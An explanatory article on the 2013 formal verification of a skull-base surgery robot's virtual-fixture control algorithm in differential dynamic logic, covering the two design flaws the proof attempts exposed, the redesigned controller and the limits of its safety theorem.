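# The formal verification of a skull-base surgery robot's control algorithm (Kouskoulas, Renshaw, Platzer and Kazanzides, 2013)

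## The robot, its tests and the logic used to check it

In *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm* (2013), Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues used machine-checked logic to examine the algorithm that an experimental skull-base surgery robot uses to keep a surgeon's tool inside planned boundaries. While trying to prove the algorithm safe, they found two flaws in its design. They then wrote a new algorithm and proved, in a mathematical model of the robot, that it is safe for any number of flat boundaries.

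David Renshaw and André Platzer were computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, and Platzer had devised the logic that the group used. Yanni Kouskoulas worked at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Peter Kazanzides, of the computer science department at Johns Hopkins, had helped build the robot. The robot was a research system, and its builders tested it on foam and cadaver heads.

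### The robot

To reach a tumour under the brain, a surgeon may first have to drill through bone at the base of the skull, close to nerves and blood vessels. Xia, Baird and colleagues built a robot, largely from existing parts, to stop the drill from straying into those structures (*An integrated system for planning, navigation and robotic assistance*, 2008). Its arm was a NeuroMate. *Formal Methods for Robotic System Control Software* (Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides, 2013), a companion article for engineers, describes the NeuroMate as a six-jointed neurosurgical arm with clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration. A commercial navigation system called StealthStation tracked optical markers, and an open-source program called 3D Slicer displayed the patient's scans and held the surgical plan.

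The surgeon and the robot hold the same drill, an arrangement known as cooperative control. A force sensor between the arm and the tool holder measures how hard and in what direction the surgeon pushes, and the robot moves the drill accordingly. Haidegger (2019), in *Probabilistic Method to Improve the Accuracy of Computer-Integrated Surgical Systems*, adds that the surgeon can let go at any time and that the rigid arm steadies the drill. The robot helps only to remove bone, and the work on the tumour that follows is ordinary surgery.

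Before the operation, the surgeon marks the region that is safe to drill by placing flat planes on a CT scan in 3D Slicer. Each plane is a virtual fixture, a software boundary that the robot should not let the tool cross. The planes extend infinitely, and the permitted region is the space on the safe side of all of them, so its boundary can have corners but never bends inward.

A plane drawn on a scan can't protect anything until the robot has its position in the operating room. A project member's blog post, *The neurosurgery robot project II* (2008), describes the steps. Someone touches at least four known points on the skull with a tracked probe to match the scan to the real head. The team moves the arm through six positions to work out where its base is relative to the tracking system. Then they bring the drill tip to the bottom of a small cone from six different angles and calculate the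 tip's position from the arm's joint readings. Each step has its own error. According to the post, the best achievable accuracy of the first step is 0.5 to 0.9 mm, and the best precision that the arm's joint sensors allow is 0.15 mm.

### The original control rule

The arm moves in response to the surgeon's push. Engineers call a scheme that turns measured force into velocity admittance control, and Kouskoulas and colleagues write the 2008 robot's version of it, slightly simplified, as

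velocity = K(p) · G(f) · f

where f is the force on the tool tip and p is the tip's position. G sets how much speed a given force produces. On the real robot it contains exponential terms, so that a surgeon can sweep across a wide area or work finely in a small one without stopping to change a setting; for their analysis the four treated it as a constant. K enforces the boundaries, and its value depends on the distance d between the tip and the plane.

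When the tool's distance d from the plane is greater than a chosen thickness D, K does not change the velocity and the tool moves freely. In the slow zone, between the plane and distance D, the robot scales the velocity by d/D, so resistance grows as the tool gets closer. Past the plane, K is zero and the tool does not move. The boundary should feel soft to the surgeon at first, then firmer, until the tool sticks.

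Kouskoulas and colleagues don't give a value for D, the thickness of the slow zone, so the 10 mm used here is only an illustration. If the tip is 2 mm from the plane, a push that would move the drill at 5 mm per second outside the slow zone moves it at 1 mm per second.

### The tests on foam and cadavers

Xia and colleagues first tested the robot on foam blocks. They cut the blocks using several different registrations (matchings of the scan to the physical object), so the results included registration error. The average placement error (how far the cut was from its planned position) and the average dimensional error (how far its size differed from the plan) were both 0.6 mm.

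They then drilled three cadaver heads at the posterior porus acusticus, the rear edge of the bony opening through which the hearing and facial nerves pass. Afterwards they took new CT scans and compared the missing bone with the plan. The drill had cut outside the virtual fixture, typically by 1 to 2 mm and at most by about 3 mm. The team judged the procedure clinically feasible and noted that the arm helped to stabilise the drill, but they wanted to reduce the overcut to about 1 mm, which they considered more clinically acceptable. Kazanzides, Xia and colleagues (2008) reported somewhat lower figures in *A cooperatively-controlled image guided robot system for skull base surgery*, a conference paper from the same team, with an average overcut of about 1 mm and a maximum of 2.5 mm.

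Three heads are a very small sample, and the measurements do not isolate the effect of the control rule, because a post-operative scan records the combined error from every step between the first scan and the end of drilling. Haidegger, who later used the same robot to study how such errors combine, gives typical ranges for image-guided systems in general: 0.1 to 0.6 mm for the intrinsic error of a component such as a robot or a tracker, 0.2 to 3 mm for registration, and 0.6 to 10 mm for the complete system in use. An overcut of 1 to 3 mm is within the range for a complete system. But these ranges describe a whole class of machines, so they can't be used to identify the source of the overcut in those three heads.

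In 2013 Kouskoulas and colleagues wrote that the original rule had been "effective in preventing the tool from penetrating the safety boundary" during the cadaver experiments. They did not mention the overcut, although Kazanzides had also co-written the earlier paper that reported it. Both accounts could be true. The robot may have kept the tip on the correct side of the plane as located by its own sensors, while the plane itself was a millimetre or two from where the surgeon had meant it to be in the bone. The overcut would then be mostly a measurement error. This explanation is plausible, but the published numbers don't establish it.

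### Why the designers wanted a different rule

A complaint about sluggish handling near boundaries led to a new rule. K scaled the whole velocity, so it slowed the tool in every direction, including straight back towards safety. In the illustration above, a surgeon 2 mm from the plane who tries to pull away at 5 mm per second also gets 1 mm per second. Sliding along the plane is just as slow, and a surgeon has to do a lot of that when finishing the wall of a cavity.

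Kazanzides set out a replacement in a note of December 2011 on combining several virtual fixtures. It reduces only the part of the motion that is perpendicular to the plane:

v₁ = v − (1 − d/D)(v · n)n

Here v is the velocity that the surgeon's push would otherwise produce, v₁ is the corrected velocity, and n is an arrow of length one, at right angles to the plane and pointing to the safe side. The product v · n is the speed along that arrow, and it is negative when the tool is heading for the plane. At the outer edge of the slow zone, d equals D, so the bracket is zero and the rule subtracts nothing. At the plane itself, d is zero and the rule removes the whole perpendicular part of the velocity, so the tool can slide along the plane but not go through it.

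If the same tip is 2 mm from the plane, with a 10 mm slow zone, and the surgeon's push would move it at 3 mm per second along the plane and 5 mm per second towards it, the old rule cuts these speeds to 0.6 and 1 mm per second. This is multiplicative damping, which scales the whole velocity by one factor and so keeps its direction. The new rule, subtractive damping, also cuts the speed towards the plane to 1 mm per second but leaves the speed along it at 3, so the drill moves in a direction more nearly parallel to the plane.

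Read literally, the formula would also slow a retreat, since it shrinks the perpendicular part whichever way that part points. That can't have been the intention, given the complaint. In their model of a single boundary, Kouskoulas and colleagues applied the reduction only while the surgeon pushes towards the plane, so the tool can leave at full speed.

When there are several planes, the robot applies the correction for each in turn, and each correction acts on the velocity produced by the previous one. The designers knew that this calculation behaved irregularly where planes meet at acute angles, but were unsure of the practical effect.

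According to the 2013 paper, the foam and cadaver experiments all used the old rule, so they do not show whether the new one, subtractive damping, would hold the drill back. Checking that required new tests or some other method.

### Writing the robot down as a hybrid program

Kouskoulas and colleagues chose to check the robot's control algorithm by formal verification. A robot like this one is a hybrid system, in which a digital program makes separate decisions and a physical tool moves continuously between them. Ordinary program verification handles the decisions and ordinary calculus handles the motion. Platzer's differential dynamic logic (dL) covers both.

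The engineer first describes the system in a notation called a hybrid program, which is meant for people and theorem provers to reason about, not to be executed. Like a normal programming language, it has assignments, sequences and loops, but it also has some less familiar parts. The statement `f := *` gives f any value, which lets the model represent a surgeon who may push in any way. The symbol ∪ gives a choice between two ways to continue. A test such as `?(a > 5)` discards every run in which the condition is false. A differential equation followed by & and a condition lets time pass and the tool move only while the condition holds.

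Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides start with a tool on a single axis, where p is its distance from a boundary at zero:

```
( f := * ;
  (  p′ = g·f         &  f ≥ 0
  ∪  p′ = g·f         &  f ≤ 0 and p ≥ D
  ∪  p′ = g·(p/D)·f   &  f ≤ 0 and p ≤ D  ) )*
```

Here p′ is the tool's velocity and g is the constant that converts force into speed. The first line picks a force. The second covers a push away from the boundary, the third a push towards it from outside the slow zone, and the fourth a push towards it from inside the zone, where the factor p/D slows the tool. The star at the end means that all four lines repeat any number of times.

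The model assigns no probabilities to these choices. A theorem about the program has to hold for every force and every choice, however unlikely, so the model needs no assumptions about how surgeons usually behave.

### The safety property

In this logic the claim that the controller works is one short formula:

safe → [ctrl] safe

Here ctrl stands for the hybrid program, and the square brackets, called the "box", mean "after every possible run of". The formula means that if the tool starts in a safe place, it will still be in a safe place whatever the surgeon does and however long the robot runs. The starting condition is necessary because no controller can keep a tool on the right side of a plane if it starts on the wrong side. Because a run of the model can stop at any instant, the tool must be safe at every moment, and a tool that crossed the plane and came back would violate the property.

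When the boundary is a plane, the tool at position p is safe if (p − r) · n ≥ 0, where r is any point on the plane and n is the normal vector pointing towards the safe side. On the single axis, this simplifies to p ≥ 0.

A proof in dL breaks the formula into smaller claims until only arithmetic on real numbers remains, which a computer can settle. A proof about a loop also needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that each pass through the loop preserves. For the one-axis robot, the invariant is p ≥ 0 itself. When the surgeon pushes away, p can only grow. When the surgeon pushes inwards from outside the slow zone, the condition on that line keeps p at D or more. Inside the slow zone, the equation has the solution p(t) = p₀·e^(gft/D), where p₀ is the starting distance. Because f is negative, p shrinks towards zero but never falls below it. KeYmaera, a theorem prover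 for dL, can complete the proof automatically once an engineer supplies the invariant.

A proof about even this small example covers more cases than any set of tests could. A surgeon can push with any force, in any direction, from any point, and change the push at any time, while each experiment tries one such sequence of pushes against one arrangement of planes. As Kouskoulas and colleagues put it, testing "only shows the presence of bugs, not their absence". The proof covers every sequence, but only within the model. The one-axis program assumes that the robot adjusts its speed at every instant, which no digital controller does, and that the tool's position is known exactly, so a proof about it could not rule out errors caused by a badly registered skull.

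### Any number of planes

The surgeon decides how many planes to place, and that created a difficulty for the logic. With three planes the property becomes

(safe₁ and safe₂ and safe₃) → [ctrl] (safe₁ and safe₂ and safe₃)

and the group did verify properties of this kind in KeYmaera for fixed numbers of planes. But a theorem about three planes is silent about a fourth. Proving the case of ten would only move the problem to eleven. Automatic checkers for hybrid systems, such as HySAT and SpaceEx, have the same limit, because they too need a definite number of boundaries before they start.

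The group therefore turned to quantified differential dynamic logic, QdL, an extension in which a single proof can range over an unspecified number of objects. They represented the planes as a list. The symbol `first` stands for the first plane, `next(i)` for the one after plane i, and `end` marks where the list stops. A tiny hybrid program walks along it:

```
i := first ; ( i := next(i) )*
```

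The loop may stop after any number of steps, so i can end at any plane in the list. The box operator requires a property to hold after every run of the program, so here it requires the property to hold for every plane. The full property is that if the tool starts on the safe side of every plane in the list, it stays on the safe side of all of them while the controller runs. The list can have any finite length, and the planes can face any direction. KeYmaeraD, a second theorem prover, checks proofs in QdL.

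Kazanzides and Kouskoulas had earlier worked with other colleagues to verify that concurrent software for surgical robots did what its programmers intended. In this project, the group checked whether the intended behaviour was itself safe. By the group's own account, stating the safety property was easier than writing a `ctrl` that faithfully modelled the robot, including its delays, and then completing the proof.

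## How attempts at proof exposed two design flaws

Kouskoulas and colleagues did not know at first what an accurate model of the robot would look like. They began with a simple one, proved what they could about it, and then added the details it lacked. They found both design flaws while doing this.

### One plane and an instant reaction

In the first model, the tool moves in two dimensions and the only boundary is the horizontal axis, with the safe side above it. On each pass through its loop, the program picks an arbitrary rate of change for each component of the surgeon's force and keeps it until the next pass, so a graph of each component over time consists of connected straight segments.

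The model has five modes. The tool moves freely when it is more than a distance D above the boundary. Within that distance, in the slow zone, subtractive damping multiplies the vertical part of a push towards the boundary by y/D, where y is the tool's height above the boundary. A push away from the boundary meets no resistance. In the last two modes, the tool is at or past the boundary and can only move back up.

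Theorem 1 of the paper states that this controller is safe. If G and D are positive and the tool starts at y ≥ 0, then y ≥ 0 at every moment of every run. The group proved the theorem in KeYmaera. The controller is safe for the same reason as in the one-axis example.

The group wrote that it was tempting to stop at this point, because it seemed obvious that the algorithm would also be safe for several planes. But the proof relies on the factor y/D being correct at every instant, which the real robot can't achieve. Its low-level circuit, which turns force into velocity, responds almost continuously, but the damping comes from software that has to compare the tool's position with every plane the surgeon has placed, and this takes time. In slides from April 2013, Kouskoulas and colleagues pointed out that the original description of the robot had also assumed a negligible lag.

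An idealised model like this is still a useful first check, because a controller that fails when it can react instantly will not work when it reacts late. However, a controller can pass this check and still fail once its reactions are delayed.

### The obstacle to adding more planes

The group encountered the problem when they tried to extend the model to any number of planes. In the instant-reaction model, each mode has its own differential equation, and the right equation depends on where the tool is relative to each plane. An engineer can write out all the combinations for a fixed number of planes, but it is difficult. Five modes per plane would give up to 25 combinations for two planes and 125 for three.

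If the number of planes is unspecified, the program can't contain such a list. It would need a loop that goes through the planes to compute the damping, and the loop would have to be inside the differential equation because the damping must be correct at every instant. Neither dL nor QdL allows this. A differential equation in a hybrid program can contain arithmetic but not another program, because that program would have to run in full at every instant. This is "more than physically impossible to implement", according to the 2013 paper, and would need an infinitely fast computer, according to the slides.

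A grammar rule in the logic revealed a false assumption about the hardware only because the group wanted one proof for any number of planes. The one-plane model contained the same assumption, and the logic's rules allowed it there. An engineer who needed exactly three planes could have written out the combinations and obtained a valid proof without learning that the controller it described could not be built.

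### Delay

The group therefore rewrote the model so that the robot reacts only at intervals. In outline, the instant-reaction program was

```
( input ;
  ( motion in mode 1  ∪  motion in mode 2  ∪  ... ) )*
```

and the delayed-reaction program is

```
( input ;
  ( settings for mode 1  ∪  settings for mode 2  ∪  ... ) ;
  t := 0 ;
  ( motion, t′ = 1  &  t ≤ ε ) )*
```

The discrete part of the program now handles the differences between the modes by choosing the damping once, before the motion begins. A single set of differential equations then describes the motion, with a clock t that starts at zero and runs at a rate of one. The condition t ≤ ε interrupts the motion after at most ε so that the program chooses the damping again. On this robot ε was 18.2 milliseconds, which corresponds to about 55 decisions per second. Steps can be shorter, so a proof has to cover every delay up to ε. Because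 the discrete part is no longer inside an equation, it can loop over any number of planes.

Engineers call the first kind of model event-triggered and the second time-triggered. Prebet and Platzer (2024), in *Uniform Substitution for Differential Refinement Logic*, write that event-triggered models are easier to verify but less realistic.

With the delay in place, the control rule fails even for one plane. Suppose that the tool is just outside the slow zone when the robot makes a decision, and that the surgeon is pushing straight at the plane with constant force. The robot applies no damping, because the tool is still in the free zone, and until the next decision the tool moves at its full free speed v. In that time it can travel a distance vε. If this is more than D, the tool passes through the whole slow zone and out the other side before the robot reacts. The condition for a breach is

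v > D/ε

The threshold is the same when the tool starts inside the slow zone. At distance d from the plane, the robot reduces the speed to v·d/D, so the tool travels vε·d/D in one step of length ε. This is more than d exactly when v is more than D/ε.

The paper gives no value for D. If D were 1 mm, the threshold would be 1 mm divided by 0.0182 seconds, or about 55 mm per second. A tool that entered at 80 mm per second would travel almost 1.5 mm in one step and could end up nearly half a millimetre past the plane. With the 10 mm slow zone used in the earlier illustrations, the threshold would be about 550 mm per second.

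The problem is worse when the surgeon's force changes during a step. In this version of the controller, the robot calculates a correction at the start of each step and subtracts the same amount until the step ends. If the surgeon isn't pushing at the start, the correction is zero for the whole step. A tool at rest 0.1 mm from the plane will therefore cross it if the surgeon starts to push just after the step begins and the tool averages more than 5.5 mm per second toward the plane over the step, however thick the slow zone is.

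Kouskoulas and colleagues wrote that whether the tool crosses the slow zone in practice depends on D, ε and the maximum speed the robot allows, but they gave a figure only for ε. A drill moving at 5 mm per second covers less than a tenth of a millimetre between decisions, which is small compared with the error in matching a scan to a skull. A tool is more likely to reach speeds that could carry it well past the plane when a hand slips, which is one of the things a virtual fixture is meant to guard against.

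The 2013 paper describes the delay problem as evident without a safety proof, although *Provable Safety in Medical Robotics*, a project page from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, credits such proofs with the discovery of both errors. Having to write down when the robot reacts revealed the problem.

Any controller that reacts with a delay has to act early enough to allow for it, whether or not it controls a surgical robot. In *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, Prebet and Platzer (2026) give the example of a car that can accelerate at a rate A or brake at a rate B and must stop before a point m. If the car could react instantly, it could safely accelerate at speed v until it reached m − v²/2B, the last point from which it could still stop. If it reacts only every T seconds, it needs an extra margin of (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv) to allow for the distance it may cover and the speed it may gain before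 the next decision. At 20 metres per second, with A = 2 and B = 5 metres per second squared and T = 0.1 seconds, it has to stop accelerating about 42.8 metres before m instead of 40.

Their paper also shows how to carry a safety proof over from the instant-reaction model to the clocked one without starting again, though the engineer must still prove that the clocked controller acts early enough to keep the car within the original limit throughout each interval. Theorem 1 could not have been carried over to the skull-base robot in this way, because the robot set its damping from the tool's position at the start of a step, without accounting for where the tool would be by the end.

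### A controller that looks ahead

Kouskoulas and colleagues next redesigned the controller to predict the tool's path. At the start of each step it uses the tool's distance from the plane, d₀, the part of the surgeon's force perpendicular to the plane, a, and the rate at which that part is changing, b. Without damping, the distance at time t would be

d(t) = d₀ + G·a·t + ½·G·b·t²

This is a parabola, and the controller has to keep it from dropping below zero before time ε. The group divided the possible paths into seven cases. In four of them, the tool does not cross the plane during the step, and the robot leaves the motion unchanged. In the other three, the tool would cross, so the robot subtracts enough of the motion towards the plane to prevent that.

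Checking only where the tool will be at the end of the step can miss a crossing during the step. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the tool is 0.05 mm from the plane and approaching at 20 mm per second, while the surgeon's changing force accelerates it away at 2,000 mm per second squared. After 10 milliseconds the tool is 0.05 mm past the plane, but by the end of the step, at 18.2 milliseconds, it is back on the safe side. One of the seven cases therefore covers paths that turn round before the step is over.

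The group temporarily left out the slow zone's gradual resistance and worked only on safety. In their companion article, Kouskoulas and colleagues describe how the resulting boundary should feel. The tool meets it without warning, slides along it easily, and tends to bounce back slightly when pressed against it. The surgeon would need another way to see how close the boundary was.

KeYmaera confirmed that this controller is safe for one plane. The two-dimensional proof in the companion article has 163 branches and 1,582 nodes, each applying one rule of the logic. A standard laptop took 19 minutes to check it. According to the slides, the group also established that the controller is safe for a single plane in three dimensions. Delay was no longer a problem when there was only one boundary.

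### Two planes that meet at a sharp angle

The robot corrects the velocity for each plane in turn, so a new correction must not undo the earlier ones. The group expressed this as a condition on two velocities: v, which the surgeon's push would produce without damping, and w, which remains after the corrections so far. For a given plane, w is acceptable if it points away from the plane or if its speed towards the plane is at most d/D times that of v. A proof by induction would then show that correcting for one more plane makes w acceptable for that plane and keeps it acceptable for the earlier ones.

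The induction failed in one case, where correcting the motion for one plane turns it towards a second plane that the surgeon's original push pointed away from. The robot then removes the new motion towards the second plane. While trying to prove this case in KeYmaera, the group found a counterexample in which removing that motion sends the tool through the first plane.

They published the counterexample as a set of algebraic conditions. The numbers below illustrate it. Plane 1 is a horizontal floor whose normal vector, n₁ = (0, 1), points up to the safe side. Plane 2 is a sloping ceiling whose normal vector, n₂ = (0.5, −0.866), points down and to the right. The planes meet at an angle of 30 degrees, and the permitted region is the thin wedge between them, which opens to the right. The tool is on the floor, so close to the corner that the robot must remove almost all motion towards either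 plane. The surgeon pushes down and to the left, requesting a velocity of (−0.5, −1).

| | Velocity | Speed away from plane 1 | Speed away from plane 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's request | (−0.5, −1) | −1 | 0.616 |
| After correcting for plane 1 | (−0.5, 0) | 0 | −0.25 |
| After correcting for plane 2 | (−0.375, −0.217) | −0.217 | 0 |

A negative speed means that the tool is moving toward the plane. The requested motion could take the tool only through the floor, since it leads away from the ceiling. Removing the downward part of that motion makes the tool slide left into the corner, where the ceiling slopes down to the floor. To keep the tool from hitting the ceiling, the robot adds a velocity of 0.25 along n₂. Because n₂ points mostly downwards, the tool now goes through the floor at a speed of 0.217.

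Reversing the order does not help. If the robot checks the ceiling first, it finds the tool moving away and changes nothing. It then corrects for the floor, which gives (−0.5, 0), and does not check the ceiling again. The tool slides left and passes through plane 2 at the corner. If the surgeon keeps pushing the same way, every later step produces the same result.

Repeating the whole cycle of corrections within one step would reduce the error without removing it. In this example, the safe velocity closest to the surgeon's request at the corner is zero, so the tool should stop. But each further round of removing one perpendicular part at a time leaves three quarters of the previous velocity, so after any finite number of rounds the tool is still moving through one plane or the other.

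This can happen only if the planes meet at an acute angle. Correcting for plane 2 adds a positive multiple c of the vector n₂ to the tool's velocity, which changes its speed away from plane 1 by c(n₁ · n₂). If the planes meet at a right angle or a wider one, n₁ · n₂ is zero or positive, so the second correction doesn't reduce that speed. If they meet at an acute angle, n₁ · n₂ is negative and the correction pushes the tool towards plane 1. In the example, n₁ · n₂ is −0.866, and multiplying it by c = 0.25 gives the −0.217 in the table.

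Even a simple set of boundaries can have acute corners. If a surgeon encloses a cavity with three planes that form a triangle in cross-section, at least two of the three corners must be acute. Kouskoulas and colleagues add that enforcing one boundary can carry a fast-moving tool across another nearby.

In the example, the velocity is already wrong when the robot calculates it, so delay does not cause this flaw and a faster computer would not fix it. The flaw can occur with only two planes, so the group's earlier proofs for fixed numbers of planes must have covered either a different version of the controller or a more limited set of arrangements.

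The counterexample applies only to sliding controllers that go through the planes one at a time and subtract only the perpendicular motion. A controller that considered all the planes together could look for a velocity safe for all of them. The 2013 paper cites earlier work on surgical robots that handled complicated boundaries by constrained optimisation, which finds the best option that meets several conditions at once, but the group did not try to verify that method.

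### What the designers already suspected

The designers had already noticed that the calculation was irregular at acute angles, but as far as they knew, this might have caused only an odd feel near a corner. The failed proof showed that the tool could leave the permitted region, and which arrangements of planes and kinds of push would let it do so.

Both results are about the model, and the group did not report trying to reproduce either failure on the robot. Repeating the foam and cadaver tests could not have revealed the acute-angle flaw, because those tests used an older rule that never turns the tool towards another plane.

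## The redesigned controller and what was proved about it

Kouskoulas and colleagues kept the prediction of the tool's path but returned to multiplicative damping, the method used in the 2008 robot. At the start of each control step, the new controller calculates a single number k between 0 and 1 and multiplies the whole velocity by k until the step ends. This can slow or stop the tool but cannot change its direction, which is set only by the surgeon's push.

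### From a predicted path to a scaling factor

The controller uses the same three quantities as before: the distance d₀, the perpendicular force a and its rate of change b. With a factor k, the distance at time t is

d(t) = d₀ + k·(G·a·t + ½·G·b·t²)

The bracketed term is the movement that would occur without damping. The controller sorts this undamped path into the seven cases the group had already worked out for the subtractive design. In the table, L is how far the tool would move towards the plane by the end of the step, and M is the farthest it would move towards the plane before turning round.

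| Case | Undamped path during the step | Factor k |
|---|---|---|
| a | Moves away from the plane, faster and faster | 1 |
| b | Heads for the plane but turns back before reaching it | 1 |
| c | Heads for the plane while slowing, and would cross it only after the step is over | 1 |
| d | Accelerates towards the plane but does not reach it in time | 1 |
| e | Accelerates towards the plane and is past it when the step ends | d₀/L |
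| f | Crosses the plane and turns back before the step ends | d₀/M |
| g | Crosses the plane while slowing, and is still heading outwards when the step ends | d₀/L |

In all three braking cases, the controller calculates k by dividing the tool's room by M, the farthest the tool would travel towards the plane. If the tool has 0.2 mm of room and would move 0.5 mm towards the plane, k is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The tool then moves 0.2 mm and touches the plane just as the step ends. In case f, M is G·a²/(2b). In the earlier example, where the tool starts 0.05 mm from the plane, crosses it and comes back, M is 0.1 mm, so k is 0.5.

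Scaling also simplified the calculation. In the subtractive design, braking changed when the tool turned back. A path in case g could therefore turn back within the step after the robot corrected it, and the group needed an extra formula to handle this. Multiplying the velocity by k leaves the turning time at −a/b, whatever the value of k.

The group then restored the gradual resistance they had left out of the previous design. In the slow zone, the robot scales the velocity by d₀/D, but only when the tool's path leads mainly towards the plane. If the path turns round during the step, the program checks whether it does so in the first or second half. A tool that approaches the plane and turns back in the first half finishes the step no closer than it started, so the robot does not resist it.

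The program first calculates the slow-zone factor, and replaces it with the smaller braking factor only if the tool would still cross the plane. With the 10 mm slow zone of the earlier illustrations, a tool 0.2 mm from the plane has a slow-zone factor of 0.02, which reduces the predicted 0.5 mm of travel to 0.01 mm, so the program doesn't use the braking factor of 0.4. For a steady push straight at the plane, the braking factor d₀/L is smaller than the slow-zone factor d₀/D only if L is greater than D, which means an undamped speed above D/ε. The older rule failed at that same speed because of the control delay. Below it, the surgeon would feel only the slow zone.

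### Why several planes no longer conflict

The program calculates a factor for each plane in the list and keeps the smallest, so the order of the planes makes no difference. If a second plane is 0.35 mm away and the tool would also move 0.5 mm towards it, that plane allows a factor of 0.7. The robot keeps the first plane's 0.4, and the tool ends the step 0.15 mm short of the second plane. If the second plane had allowed only 0.3, the robot would have used 0.3, and the tool would have stopped 0.05 mm short of the first.

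If a factor keeps the tool on the safe side of a plane, any smaller factor does too. At any moment in the step, the tool with k = 0.4 is on the straight line between its starting point and where it would be with k = 0.7. Both of those points are on the safe side of the second plane and, because the plane is flat, so is every point between them. Subtractive damping offered no such guarantee because it changed the direction of motion.

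In the 30-degree wedge where the subtractive design failed, the tool rests on the floor while the surgeon pushes down and to the left. The floor's factor is 0, and the ceiling's is 1 because the push is away from the ceiling. The robot applies the factor of 0, so the tool correctly stops.

The argument fails for a boundary that bulges into the permitted region, since the bulge could lie across the line between two safe points. For such shapes, Kouskoulas and colleagues suggested a program that adds and removes planes as the tool moves, so that the tool is always inside a region without such bulges. The program could drop a plane at any time, and could add one at the start of a step if the tool was already on the plane's safe side. They left verifying this idea to future work.

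### The price of scaling

With multiplicative damping, the tool tends to stick at a boundary. Once it touches a plane, a push that points even slightly into the plane is multiplied by zero, so the tool does not slide. In their companion article, Kouskoulas and colleagues contrast this "sticky" contact with the slippery feel of a subtractive boundary.

The new controller only partly resolves the complaint about sluggish handling near boundaries. A surgeon can pull straight back from a plane at full speed, but in the slow zone, pushing partly towards the plane also slows motion along it, as under the 2008 rule. To finish the wall of a cavity at normal speed, the surgeon would have to push parallel to the plane or slightly away from it.

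The stickiness is worse at sharp corners. A tool at the tip of the 30-degree wedge touches both planes, and in two dimensions only a push within the 30-degree range of directions back into the wedge can move it. The group did not report a trial of the new controller with surgeons, so it is unknown how much the stickiness would bother them.

### Theorem 2 and its proof

The paper's main result, Theorem 2, covers any number of planes in three dimensions, with any position and orientation. If the tool starts on the safe side of every plane, it stays there for as long as the controller runs.

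The theorem has a few further conditions, most of them formalities. The gain G, the slow-zone thickness D and the longest control step ε must be positive, and k must not start out negative. Each normal vector must have length one. In the list of planes, nothing may follow the end marker, and no two planes may be followed by the same plane. The theorem does not require the planes to leave any room for the tool. If they contradict one another, no starting point is safe, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

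The proof nests one induction inside another. The outer induction is over control steps, and the inner one is over the planes within each step. For each plane, the group had to prove that the chosen factor keeps the tool on the safe side and that the extra damping does not make the tool cross any plane the program has already handled.

The inner induction splits into 140 main cases (10 × 7 × 2). There are ten ways of setting the slow-zone factor (one for a tool outside the slow zone, eight for a tool inside it and one for a tool at or past the plane), seven kinds of path, and two possible results when the program compares the new factor with the smallest so far. If the group had overlooked a kind of path or miscalculated a factor, the proof would have failed at that case.

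The complete proof has 156,024 steps. The group wrote a script by hand to guide KeYmaeraD through it, specifying some steps individually and leaving others to reusable automatic strategies. A laptop took 70 minutes to check the three-dimensional proof, mostly on arithmetic in branches that the group had not optimised. The two-dimensional version took about two minutes.

The full proof covers every possible number of planes and was practical to check. It has about a hundred times as many steps as the single-plane proof in the companion article but took less than four times as long to check, and its two-dimensional version took less time than the single-plane proof. These counts are only roughly comparable because the group used different provers for the two, KeYmaera and KeYmaeraD.

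### What the model assumes

A proof can't show that its model is realistic, as Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017) point out in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*. The surgical model simplifies the robot in several ways.

In the model, the controller has exact values for the tool's position and the surgeon's force, with no sensor or registration error, and the gain G is constant.

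The model treats the tool as a single point. A real cutting burr has width, so a burr whose centre stopped at a plane would still remove bone on the far side, unless the plane had been moved inwards to allow for it. The model also leaves out the tool's orientation, so the theorem does not cover the shaft behind the tip.

Kouskoulas and colleagues assume that the arm carries out every velocity command perfectly. Their slides give a fuller control law, in which the robot also responds to torque and converts the result into joint speeds, but the model omits that conversion. In the companion article, they explicitly assume that the low-level circuit is fast and accurate enough for its imperfections to be negligible.

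Calculation takes no time in the model; only motion does. So ε has to be long enough to cover the program's pass through all the planes. The theorem holds for any positive ε, but a surgeon who placed very many planes might push the real robot past 18.2 milliseconds.

The assumption about the surgeon's force is probably the least realistic. The force changes at a constant rate within each step, which is a reasonable approximation over 18 milliseconds, but the order of events in the model is harder to justify. Each pass through the loop begins by picking the rate at which the force will change. The controller uses this rate to choose k, and then the tool moves while the force changes at exactly that rate. The controller is therefore given the force's future rate of change, which a real robot could only estimate from past readings. This is an inference from the order of the lines in the published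 program, and Kouskoulas and colleagues do not discuss it.

The difference could matter in the earlier example of a tool at rest 0.1 mm from a plane. If the robot measures no force and no change in force, the model allows a factor of 1, and a push that begins a moment later could carry the tool across the plane, as before. Theorem 2 does not cover this case, because in the model the controller would have had information about the push.

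The model also allows the robot to apply the slow-zone factor to a tool at rest. With a 10 mm slow zone, that factor would be 0.01, and the surgeon would have to push hard enough to move an undamped tool at about 550 mm per second to cause the same breach. An engineer building the controller would therefore have good reason to choose the smaller factor.

According to KeYmaera's *Case Study*, a web page on the robot proofs by Platzer's group, the proof guarantees that the algorithm is safe "for all possible inputs". That guarantee holds for the model, in which an input is a force whose rate of change the controller already knows.

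### Safety without a guarantee of movement

Theorem 2 requires every run of the controller to be safe. A robot that never moved would satisfy this requirement, so the theorem does not establish that the tool can always move away from a boundary.

The published model even permits something close to this. When the tool is exactly on a plane, two branches of the program apply. One accounts for the direction of the surgeon's push and lets the tool retreat, while the other sets the factor to zero regardless of the push. Since the braking rule can bring the tool exactly to the plane, in some runs of the model the tool stops there and never moves again. The group wanted the tool to move freely away from a boundary, and an engineer would presumably implement the branch that allows this, but the theorem holds whichever branch is used.

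Proving that the tool can leave would require another dL operator, the diamond ⟨ ⟩, which means "after at least one run of". This kind of property is called a liveness property. Platzer's group later proved several liveness properties for ground robots using KeYmaera X, the successor to KeYmaera.

Mitsch and colleagues proved that a robot driving along a straight lane can reach a target zone and will never overshoot it, provided the zone is long enough for the robot to stop in. They also proved that a robot can cross an intersection without hitting another vehicle. The second proof assumes that the other vehicle keeps moving at some minimum speed, because otherwise it could block the intersection forever.

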